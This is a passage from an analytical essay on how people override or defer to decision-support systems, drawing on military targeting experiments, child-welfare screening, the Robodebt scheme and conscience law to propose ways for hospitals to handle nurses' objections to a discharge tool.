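In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report two experiments in which Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when software recommended them than when a person did. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and asked 2,015 participants whether to approve strikes. Some participants received their information from the software, and others from human intelligence officers. The result runs against the idea that software takes moral weight off its users, which might lead them to approve more strikes.

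According to Shereshevsky's (2026) summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

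Soldiers who hesitate most when civilians are at risk might seem to be raising moral objections. But the gap between the groups measures how participants felt about the *source* of the information. An officer who thinks it wrong to kill ten civilians to reach one junior fighter should refuse whether software or a colleague found the fighter. Some invented approval rates show the difference:

| | Human analyst | Software |
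|---|---|---|
| Few civilians at risk | 80% | 76% |
| Many civilians at risk | 50% | 36% |

The source is the same throughout the first column, so the fall from 80% to 50% reflects concern for civilians. The 14-point gap in the bottom row reflects an additional distrust of the software. It is wider than the 4-point gap above it because people want to be surer of the facts when a mistake would kill more civilians. That caution is morally sensible, but better evidence would remove it, so it isn't a moral objection.

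For most participants, doubt about the facts seems to explain the preference for a human source better than an objection of principle does. In the experiment, more detail about a target closed the gap between the human and machine sources, but more detail would not answer the objection that it is wrong to kill based on information from a machine, however accurate. Some participants may still have held that objection. The team's project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, mentions gaps in accountability as a reason why people might prefer a human source.

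Approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader who commented on the paper's tables at Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A low approval rate can therefore reflect the characteristics of the decision-makers as well as the information the system shows them.

Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Its participants also knew that nobody would die, and they had no commander waiting for an answer.

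### Identifying aircraft

In another experiment, participants could check the advice themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this opinion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was right.

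In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell when the AI was wrong. Members of the public still followed its wrong advice about 18% of the time, compared with 8% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also responded sensibly to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

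Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the cadets' greater skill at the task could also explain it. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, whereas the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should correct for part of this difference. However, the researchers also surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

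The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, it counts cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer as averse to the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, although random advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

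They also give a real example of a disastrous override. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Cummings puts more blame on the display, which left the crew to work out whether the plane was climbing or descending. On either account, the crew went against good information because they were mistaken about the facts, not because they had a moral objection.

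### Deciding whether to shoot

The West Point experiment stopped at identification, so no participant had to decide whether to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested that decision with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 video clips while controlling the crosshair of a simulated remote weapon. In the scenario, they were protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

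In each clip, a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software draws around the things it detects. The researchers made some labels correct and others wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. What the stranger was holding mattered far more. In one series of clips, trainees decided correctly much less often when the object was a camera than when it was a rifle, so their typical mistake was to shoot someone harmless.

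Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore the labels. The experiment had only 81 participants, so its estimates are imprecise and it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

The scoring also did not separate moral objections from mistakes. The researchers defined the ethically correct decision as the one that the laws of war and the trainees' orders required. If a trainee saw a boy of about 14 aim a rifle at the patrol and recognised the threat, but held fire because they thought it wrong to kill him, the experiment would have scored that decision as an error, the same as failing to notice the rifle.

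### Moral dilemmas

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied moral judgement directly. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's view. The other participants first heard answers from one of three sources:

- six other people on a video call, who were working for the researchers
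- a supposed AI that gave only its answer
- a supposed AI that added a justification of one or two sentences

For 12 of the dilemmas, these answers contradicted what most people consider right. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, which let the researchers control exactly what it said.

Participants conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that did not, by 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a large difference. The AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the six people, and the difference of 0.22 between them was not statistically significant.

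Each participant answered aloud and then wrote an answer on an individual form. Among participants in the company of other people, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the other AI. People can evidently agree aloud with a group while privately objecting. The AI's reasons seem to have changed what participants thought, at least for the few moments between speaking and writing. One participant who had taken the AI's hints said afterwards, "I felt that the authorship was mine".

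If the same is true of nurses, then colleagues and software suppress objections in different ways. A nurse who gives in to the rest of the ward still has an objection and might record it if asked in private, but one persuaded by the software no longer has an objection to record.

The effect sizes need confirmation, partly because the paper describes its measure confusingly. It takes its reference answers from the control group, but counts closeness to those answers as following advice that contradicted the control group. It is also uncertain how much reasons matter, since ChatGPT's advice swayed people in the earlier experiment even when it came without reasons.

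### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants decided | Whether they could check the advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Better when they received more detail |
| Kahn and colleagues | Whether an aircraft was hostile | Yes, in the easier rounds |
| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot a stranger | Yes, by watching the video |
| Venerina and colleagues | What was right in a dilemma | No, because no fact would settle it |

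These studies can all be right, because their participants had different access to evidence. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, so a label added little. The Israeli participants could not see the target and had to rely on a source. Many preferred a human source until they learned more about the evidence. Participants in the dilemma experiment had no evidence to inspect, so a short argument may have been the most useful thing they were given.

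The studies also used different standards of comparison. *Black Box Warfare* compared trust in software with trust in people, and someone who trusts software less than a colleague may still trust both too much. The West Point study compared participants' decisions with the truth. By that standard, the same person can show automation bias by following bad advice in one round and algorithm aversion by ignoring good advice in the next.

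The timing of advice may also matter. The West Point cadets committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas participants in the dilemma experiment received the AI's advice first. It is probably easier to stand by a judgement you have already made than to form one after receiving advice that seems well informed. None of the four studies tested this by reversing the order.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

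People who review recommendations face a queue of cases and superiors who want results. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used Lavender, which scored how likely a Palestinian was to belong to a militant group, and the Gospel, which suggested targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers.

Accounts conflict on how carefully people checked these suggestions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites investigative reports of checks that took less than a minute. It says the short checks probably resulted from a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. A reader on Schneier on Security quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that vetting took between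 three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

The Post's sources also say that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. One person said that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male. If that is accurate, an analyst who approved a target quickly may have been following policy rather than showing automation bias. Retraining analysts to distrust the software would not fix this. An analyst who thought the policy was wrong would need to reach the commanders who set it.

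The Israeli military told the Post that claims its use of AI endangers lives are "off the mark", and that the tools have made targeting more accurate and minimised collateral damage. An intelligence official said an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. Most of the Post's sources who criticised the system were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute.

Even junior analysts in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, could once bypass their immediate superiors and take a warning directly to top commanders, according to the Post. Two former senior military leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They were complaining about missed signs of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but an analyst with a moral objection would have wanted the same access.

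Some people objected by leaving. The London Review of Books' *kill lists* describes an Israeli intelligence reservist who found the number of deaths in Gaza increasingly hard to accept. He and 41 other reservists signed an open letter explaining why they would no longer serve in the war. Override records would not include refusals like these, because people who have left their posts don't reject recommendations.

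The 2026 war in Iran moved even faster. Georgia Tech (2026), citing the Washington Post, says that the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly with the help of Anthropic's Claude and a targeting system called Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each one, since many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. US policy also requires human oversight of the use of force, but CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when a military associates success with the speed and scale of its targeting.

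Speed can weaken moral objections even if every target is lawful and every review is careful. As Shereshevsky points out, the laws of war permit armed forces to attack lawful targets but don't require them to. Forces have often held back for moral reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack everything. Israel's former chief of staff said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. When targets were scarce, an analyst who objected to one might have prevented a strike that day, but with 100 new targets a day, the military can move on to the next.

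A long list of targets can also hide the option of not striking. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-generated lists may narrow the choice so much that reviewers never see the alternatives, or see them only as a formality. A reviewer who thinks there should be no strikes that night could reject the targets one by one, but the military might interpret this as unusual fussiness about targets rather than an objection to striking at all.

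### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Public officials also override decision-support systems, and researchers have studied this for years in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each case from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years.

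For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether staff still followed the tool. They were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging evidence from real decisions against automation bias. Staff had information from the caller that the tool lacked, much as the Australian trainees could see what was in the stranger's hands.

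*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. Staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

In interviews, staff said that they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations, so their overrides were not necessarily moral objections to a biased tool. Suppose the tool gives a family a high score partly because poverty has brought the parents into contact with many public services. One worker might override the score because those contacts are weak evidence of danger to this child. Another might accept the prediction but override the score because they think it unjust to investigate a family more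 readily for being poor. Only the second worker has a moral objection, but either override would reduce the number of investigations by one.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues came closer to identifying people's motives by interviewing staff and watching them work. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), they found that how much staff relied on the tool depended on what else they knew about a case, what they thought the tool could do and what pressures they felt from their organisation. Staff also noticed that the tool predicted events over two years, whereas they were often trying to decide whether a child was safe now. Someone who rejects scores for this reason may think that every prediction is accurate but that the county is asking the wrong question. That can be an objection of principle, and the researchers needed interviews to find it.

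### Design choices that affect objections

The experiments support some changes to the discharge tool, though usually indirectly.

The hospital could ask for the nurse's own judgement before the tool displays its score. The West Point study used this order, and the cadets seldom followed bad advice. Asking first would also reveal some objections from nurses who then comply. If a nurse enters "keep overnight", then sees the score of 78 and accepts the discharge, the record will contain both answers, and the hospital can ask why the nurse changed course. The extra step takes a few seconds per patient. Its main weakness is that nurses who want to avoid questions may learn to enter whatever they expect the tool to recommend.

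Explanations can help or suppress objections, depending on their content. Extra detail about a target helped the Israeli participants evaluate the software's recommendations, while short moral arguments drew the Russian participants towards answers that most people reject. The discharge tool should therefore show the nurse the readings behind the 78 and state that it doesn't account for bereavement, so the nurse knows that part of the decision is theirs. It shouldn't add that another patient needs the bed more, because that is a moral argument for discharge.

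Even an explanation of the facts could unintentionally reduce moral objections. A nurse who distrusts the tool may look more closely at every patient it recommends sending home, and notice the widow's situation while checking her blood pressure. If a good explanation removes that distrust, the nurse may stop looking so closely. None of the four experiments measured this, but a hospital could compare how often nurses mention patients' circumstances before and after it adds explanations.

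Spoken and written answers differed in the dilemma experiment, which is a reason to let nurses respond individually before the team discusses a case. The flight simulator results from Skitka's team suggest that making people answerable for their decisions also helps, provided that the hospital asks about the recommendations they accept as well as those they override.

Cummings's argument is a reason to reduce the distance between the user and the patient. The bed manager's list could show a line from the nurse about each patient next to the score, or the hospital could require the person who approves a discharge to speak to the patient first. Nobody has tested whether either change would produce more moral objections. The conversation seems more promising because a busy manager can skip a line of text.

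Time and workload may matter most, but the evidence on them is weaker. Cummings reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution during the Iraq war, in which Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. The operators also had confusing displays and too little training, so the accidents don't isolate the effect of time. The accounts from Gaza don't isolate it either, because pressure, fatigue and looser rules occurred together. None of the four experiments compared people with heavy and light caseloads.

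A hospital could get better evidence from its own records by comparing how often nurses override the tool on busy and quiet evenings for patients with similar scores. If they object half as often when the ward is full, they are probably either too rushed to notice problems or more willing to send patients home because others need the beds. To find out which, the hospital could bring in an extra nurse on randomly chosen busy evenings. More objections on those evenings than on other busy ones would suggest that nurses had been too rushed, because an extra nurse doesn't free any beds.

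## What happens after an objection is raised

Once the nurse has objected, somebody has to decide where the widow sleeps tonight, and the nurse might be able to do that alone. If the nurse objects to the tool itself, somebody also has to decide whether the hospital should keep using it. That decision is up to people the nurse may never have met.

### Routes for an objection

| Route | Disagreement it suits | What happens to the widow | Main weakness |
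|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse decides alone | A clear factual error, or a moral exception that costs other people little | She stays | Nobody checks the nurse's judgement |
| The case pauses for a second opinion | A doubtful fact or a moral exception | She stays until a colleague replies | The colleague may be too busy to look properly |
| A supervisor or ethics committee rules | A moral exception that takes something from another patient | Someone weighs her night against the other patient's need for the bed | A committee may take days |
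| Another nurse takes over the task | Conscientious refusal | She goes home | The act still happens |
| The hospital reviews the tool | An objection of principle | Nothing changes tonight | Managers may end up reviewing their own choice |

A hospital can combine these. The nurse could pause the discharge, the senior nurse could rule on it within the hour, and an ethics committee could decide the following month what the ward should do about newly bereaved patients in general. An objection to a decision can also become a refusal to carry it out. If the senior nurse says the widow must go, the nurse may refuse to put her in the taxi.

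The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody replies to the objection. If the discharge goes ahead after an hour without a reply, a busy senior nurse can overrule the objection without reading it, but if the hold lasts until someone lifts it, any nurse can block a bed all night. For the widow, the hold should probably continue unless another patient urgently needs the bed, because an unnecessary night in hospital does her little harm.

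Another problem is that junior committee members may defer to senior ones. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a procedure that might help. Each participant writes a short answer about the risks of an AI system and reads it aloud without comment, while the others note it down as faithfully as they can. Each then picks out a recommendation someone else made. The pilots, at a company, with AI researchers and with students, tested whether groups could do the exercise and what they got from it, so they don't show that it leads to better rulings. But the Russian dilemma experiment also supports having people write down their answers before a discussion.

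### Conscientious objection in medicine

Medicine has decades of experience with staff who decline to take part in a lawful procedure. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, anyone with a conscientious objection may refuse to take part in an abortion, unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health.

Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, two midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow, objected to supervising and supporting the staff who carried out abortions. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right to refuse to take part in abortions covers hands-on participation but not managerial tasks such as allocating staff.

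This distinction is hard to apply to decision-support systems, because a person's whole part in an act may be one click. The nurse who helps the widow into a taxi clearly takes part in the discharge. The bed manager who sits in an office and accepts the system's recommendation looks more like the Glasgow midwives, although accepting it may do more to send the widow home than anything the nurse does. Neither could rely on the Abortion Act anyway, because British conscience clauses cover specific procedures and discharge is not one of them.

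Objectors usually have to make sure the patient can get help from someone else. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment in the midwives' case, described a duty to refer as a general feature of conscience clauses in health care. A 2008 law in the Australian state of Victoria requires doctors who object to abortion to refer the woman to a practitioner who does not. Some objectors think that referring a patient makes them complicit. Rostering software could reduce this difficulty by giving the case to a willing colleague before the objector sees it, so the objector never has to choose a replacement.

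A hospital needs to know about an objection in advance so that it can plan its roster. Under Italy's 1978 abortion law, staff who object send a declaration to the health authority and to their hospital's medical director, normally within a month of starting work. If they declare later, the exemption begins after a month, which gives the hospital time to change the roster. The exemption covers the abortion itself but not care before or after it, and does not apply when the objector's help is indispensable to save a woman in imminent danger. An objector who takes part in an abortion outside such an emergency loses the exemption immediately.

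Software could represent this kind of declaration far more easily than the nurse's note about the widow. The roster has to record a name, a procedure, a start date and the emergency exception, but not the person's reasons. But staff can declare objections only to acts they can name in advance, so no nurse could have declared an objection in January to sending home a woman whose husband would die in March.

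When people declare an objection, their colleagues also have to take on the work they decline. About six in ten Italian gynaecologists have declared an objection to abortion in recent years, so the rest perform all the abortions, and some women have to travel to get one. A hospital that let nurses decline certain discharges would need to check how many willing staff remained on each shift, and might have to limit how many could decline at once.

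### Unlawful orders and lawful ones

Armed forces treat an objection differently depending on whether the order is unlawful. Soldiers have a duty to refuse an order to commit an obvious crime, such as shooting prisoners. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a superior's order does not excuse a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful.

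Moral objections to lawful orders have much less standing. According to the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a person's conscience, religion or philosophy "cannot justify or excuse the disobedience of an otherwise lawful order". Courts may also infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a soldier who refuses risks being wrong about the law.

Suppose a targeting system recommends a strike on a junior fighter. The strike would probably kill ten civilians, and military lawyers accept that those deaths are proportionate. An analyst who agrees with the lawyers but still thinks the strike is wrong can argue with the commander. But if the commander gives a direct order, the analyst has to obey or risk a court martial. The US military releases conscientious objectors only if they oppose war in any form, so an objection to this strike or even to this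 war would not qualify.

Germany gives soldiers more freedom to refuse work on grounds of conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005, ruling that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience even as a serving officer.

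Where only illegality can stop a strike, analysts have a reason to present moral objections as legal ones. The lawyers would then answer a question the analyst did not have, and the objection would appear in the record as a misunderstanding of the law. A targeting system could let analysts enter legal and moral objections separately. A claim of illegality would suspend the strike and go to a legal adviser, while a moral objection would go to the commander, who would have to answer it before approving the strike. Analysts might still choose the legal entry because it would suspend the strike.

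### The Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years despite officials' warnings that it was both wrong and unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services tried to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had reported correctly or face a debt.

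For example, suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, and received benefits for the other half, when she reported earning nothing. Her average over the full year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The method would therefore treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, although all her reports were true.

Before July 2015, the department compared tax and welfare records, and compliance officers investigated the most suspicious files by hand, about 20,000 a year. From July 2015, officers themselves applied the new method to files, and a year later an online system took over much of the work. Only the 2015 version resembles a decision-support system, because staff still handled each case.

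Colleen Taylor was one of these compliance officers. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" and so to commit fraud (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She then took her concerns to her assistant director and director, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

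In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that it had not changed how it assessed income or recovered debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

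Taylor's warning was partly factual. Many of the debts did not exist, and the old manual checks would have shown this. But she was also making a moral claim when she described what staff were doing to people on low incomes as stealing.

People with more authority had no more success. Macdonald recounts that a senior official in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, objected in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during a 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating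 within the law. The scheme ended shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was not lawful. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed debts.

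The department kept a record of Taylor's objection, which the Royal Commission quoted years later, but the objection did not change the outcome. The commission concluded that the focus on promised savings meant it was "never an option to stop". According to SBS, a later inquiry into public servants' conduct found that people in the department often saw criticism as delaying government policy. Other officers may not have shared Taylor's experience, and the commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical.

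The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, with a process for managers to review it and respond. It also asked the government to consider a body that would audit automated decisions, including for fairness. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The feedback process would help staff whose managers never reply, but Taylor did get replies, and even a meeting. She still needed an answer, with reasons, from somebody who could suspend the scheme and did not depend on its savings.

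### Objecting one case at a time

Compliance officers could not have stopped Robodebt by handling their own files well. If an officer had ignored the averaging method, properly checked five files a day for 200 days a year, and cancelled every false debt, that would have protected at most 1,000 people a year. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, put the number of victims at 433,000, so the officer would have helped about 0.2% of them in a year.

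These corrections might even have made the scheme look better. A manager would see each one as an ordinary review that found no debt, and the people whose debts the officer had cancelled would have no reason to complain. The officer's objection to the method would appear in the files only as 1,000 unrelated decisions about individuals.

A nurse who thinks no ward should use the discharge tool also can't convey that objection by rejecting its recommendations. If the nurse rejects every recommendation, the manager will probably conclude that the nurse is unreliable and give the job to somebody else. If the nurse rejects only the worst ones, the hospital will conclude that the nurse objects to those discharges and accepts the rest.

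The nurse therefore needs a way to object to the tool without attaching the objection to a patient. The objection should go to someone outside the team that chose the tool, who must answer in writing by a deadline. The hospital could also automatically start a review once, say, five staff members file the same objection within three months.

But the number of objections is a poor trigger by itself, because one person may notice a real problem before anyone else does. A single credible claim that a system is unlawful should be enough to require independent legal advice, and managers shouldn't be able to cancel the request. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was legal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Campbell then told staff to stop working on that advice.

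### How much a few overrides can change

Staff can also have more influence than an organisation intended. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers a government that chooses an algorithm to promote social goals, such as fair access to training for unemployed people. Caseworkers make the final decisions and may have other priorities.

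To estimate their influence, the researchers ran a simulation on 506 records about housing in the Boston area. A model classified each record according to whether local house prices were above the median. Training maximised the model's fit to the data, minus a penalty:

*w*₁*ρ*₁ + *w*₂*ρ*₂

Each *ρ* measures how far the model's positive decisions depart from an even balance on one sensitive attribute, either a measure of the area's Black population or the area's property tax rate. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ represent how much the government cares about each attribute, and the researchers set them to 0.5 and 0.25.

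They then searched for other weights that would have led to the same decisions in at least 99% of the 506 cases, which allows about five differences, and found a wide range. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that caseworkers who are allowed to change just 1% of decisions can make the government's chosen values less clear and partly determine which values the system puts into practice.

A less worrying interpretation of the result is that if very different weights lead to almost the same decisions, the choice of weights may not matter much for most people. Five overrides in 506 cases could still matter a great deal to the five people affected, and to a small group if all five belonged to it.

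A second test is more relevant to moral objections. The researchers corrected a growing number of the model's decisions to match the true answers, choosing the cases at random and averaging over 1,000 runs. As corrections increased, the decisions became less balanced on the sensitive attributes, because the true answers reflected existing inequalities. Caseworkers whose corrections were all accurate could therefore have undermined a fairness goal without knowing it.

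The last test divided the records into two groups, as if different offices handled them, and compared three ways of making decisions:

| Strategy | Imbalance on race measure | Imbalance on tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 6.65 | 3.40 | 0.45 |
| Each office corrects some factual errors | 7.99 | 3.56 | 0.55 |
| Each office pursues the government's goals among its own cases | 5.94 | 3.88 | 0.48 |

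Even offices that shared the government's goals produced a different mix of results than the single policy did, because no office could see the whole population. The researchers suggest showing caseworkers running totals of everyone's decisions. They also want clear limits on caseworkers' discretion and a review of the reasons when a caseworker often departs from the recommendations.

The figures are too imprecise to show how large these effects are. The standard errors for the race measure are above 0.5, so the differences between strategies could be due to chance. All three accuracies are close to what guessing would achieve when cases are split in two at the median. The caseworkers were simulated, so none of them had spoken to an applicant. The simulation does show that good local decisions may not produce the overall result the organisation wants.

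### When an objection should prevail

Aristotle gave the classic argument for exceptions in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, so they will sometimes give the wrong result, and a fair judge then decides as the lawmaker would have if present. The historian Lorraine Daston, whose work Crafa and Scantamburlo draw on, similarly treats recognising exceptions as part of applying a rule well. On this view, the nurse who keeps the widow overnight is serving the purpose of the discharge policy, since whoever wrote it presumably didn't want to send newly bereaved people home to an empty house.

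The objector also often has information that the system lacks, because caseworkers meet the applicant and nurses talk to the patient. But as Tschiatschek and colleagues point out, meeting face to face also creates an opportunity for prejudice. A caseworker may notice that an applicant is frightened, or may dislike the applicant's accent.

Even an objector without prejudice may treat similar cases differently. Suppose a man in the next bay also scores 78 and lost his wife on Sunday too. He is brusque with staff, so nobody has sat with him, and he goes home that evening. He has a fair complaint even if the widow's stay was right. The best remedy would be to keep them both, but the ward may not have two beds to spare.

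The nurse doesn't bear the consequences of the extra night either. If the ward is full, a patient in the emergency department waits longer on a trolley, and the nurse's colleagues may have to look after more people. The waiting patient can't argue with the nurse, because the two have never met.

These arguments support different rules for different objections. The widow's hold should take effect immediately when the ward has empty beds, because it is easy to reverse and does little harm to others. When another patient is waiting, someone who knows about both patients should decide quickly. A conscientious refusal should normally excuse the objector from the task, but it shouldn't block the patient's access to care. An objection of principle shouldn't let one nurse switch off a tool that the whole hospital uses, but the hospital should have to answer it.

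The harm caused by delay also matters. Suspending a disputed Robodebt demand would have made the government wait longer for its money, while collecting a false debt could leave a person unable to pay the rent. Because wrongful collection could do so much more harm, even a fairly uncertain objection should have been enough to pause collection until somebody checked the file. In a medical emergency or under enemy fire, though, waiting can be the more dangerous choice.

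### Public reasons, second review and audits

One safeguard is to ask objectors for a public reason, meaning one they could give to everyone the decision affects. The nurse could tell the widower, "Nobody should spend the first nights after a death alone if we have a bed," but "She reminds me of my aunt" would not be a public reason. Stating the reason in general terms also makes it easier to see that it applies to him.

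The test will catch favouritism more often than prejudice, because a prejudiced reason may sound respectable. For example, a nurse who dislikes a patient can write that he "would not cope with a longer stay". The test can also penalise people who sense that something is wrong but can't yet explain it. An unexplained objection should therefore still be enough for a short pause, and a public reason should be required only to extend it.

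A second reviewer can question the reason, provided the reviewer doesn't have a stake in the answer. A senior nurse whose performance rating depends on free beds is a poor choice, and so is a close colleague who shares the first nurse's assumptions about which patients deserve sympathy. The hospital could hide the patient's name and ethnicity from the reviewer, although the morally relevant facts will sometimes reveal them. The reviewer should also look at a few patients whom nobody objected to sending home, because otherwise the widower's case would never reach review.

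Audits can find patterns that no single review would reveal. Suppose that over a year a hospital's tool recommends discharge for 400 patients who live alone, 300 of them fluent in English. Nurses keep 30 of the fluent speakers (10%) overnight on moral grounds, but only 2 of the other 100 (2%). This gap could arise without prejudice if nurses learn about bereavements only from patients who can chat with them. In that case, asking every patient about recent losses, with an interpreter if necessary, could remove the gap, but retraining the nurses to be fair would achieve little.

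A single ward would struggle to detect this. If it had only 20 patients who were not fluent, and nurses treated everyone equally, there would still be a 12% chance that they kept none of the 20. Several wards would have to pool their records. Even then, the audit would miss unrecorded objections.

Auditors also need to compare the final decisions with what the tool would have done by itself. In Allegheny County, for example, staff narrowed the racial gap that the screening tool alone would have produced. Auditors who looked only at overrides would have seen staff departing from the tool differently for Black and white families, and might have told them to stop.

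## Protection for people who override, and control of override records

A hospital can review its nurses' objections, or audit them for bias, only if it keeps a record of who raised them. The same record lets a manager rank the nurses by how often they override the discharge tool and question whoever ranks highest.

Such a ranking can easily mislead. Suppose two nurses each receive 200 recommendations a year. One works mornings and overrides 6, while the other works evenings, when patients are more likely to go home to a dark, empty house, and overrides 24. Each might have made the same decisions on the other's shift, but the ranking makes the evening nurse look four times as stubborn.

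Nurses who expect a ranking may override less often or give false reasons, so the hospital could have a complete but inaccurate record. Deleting the names might not help objectors, though. Colleen Taylor's emails about Robodebt carried her name, so a public inquiry could later establish that she had warned her superiors, and when.

### nH Predict

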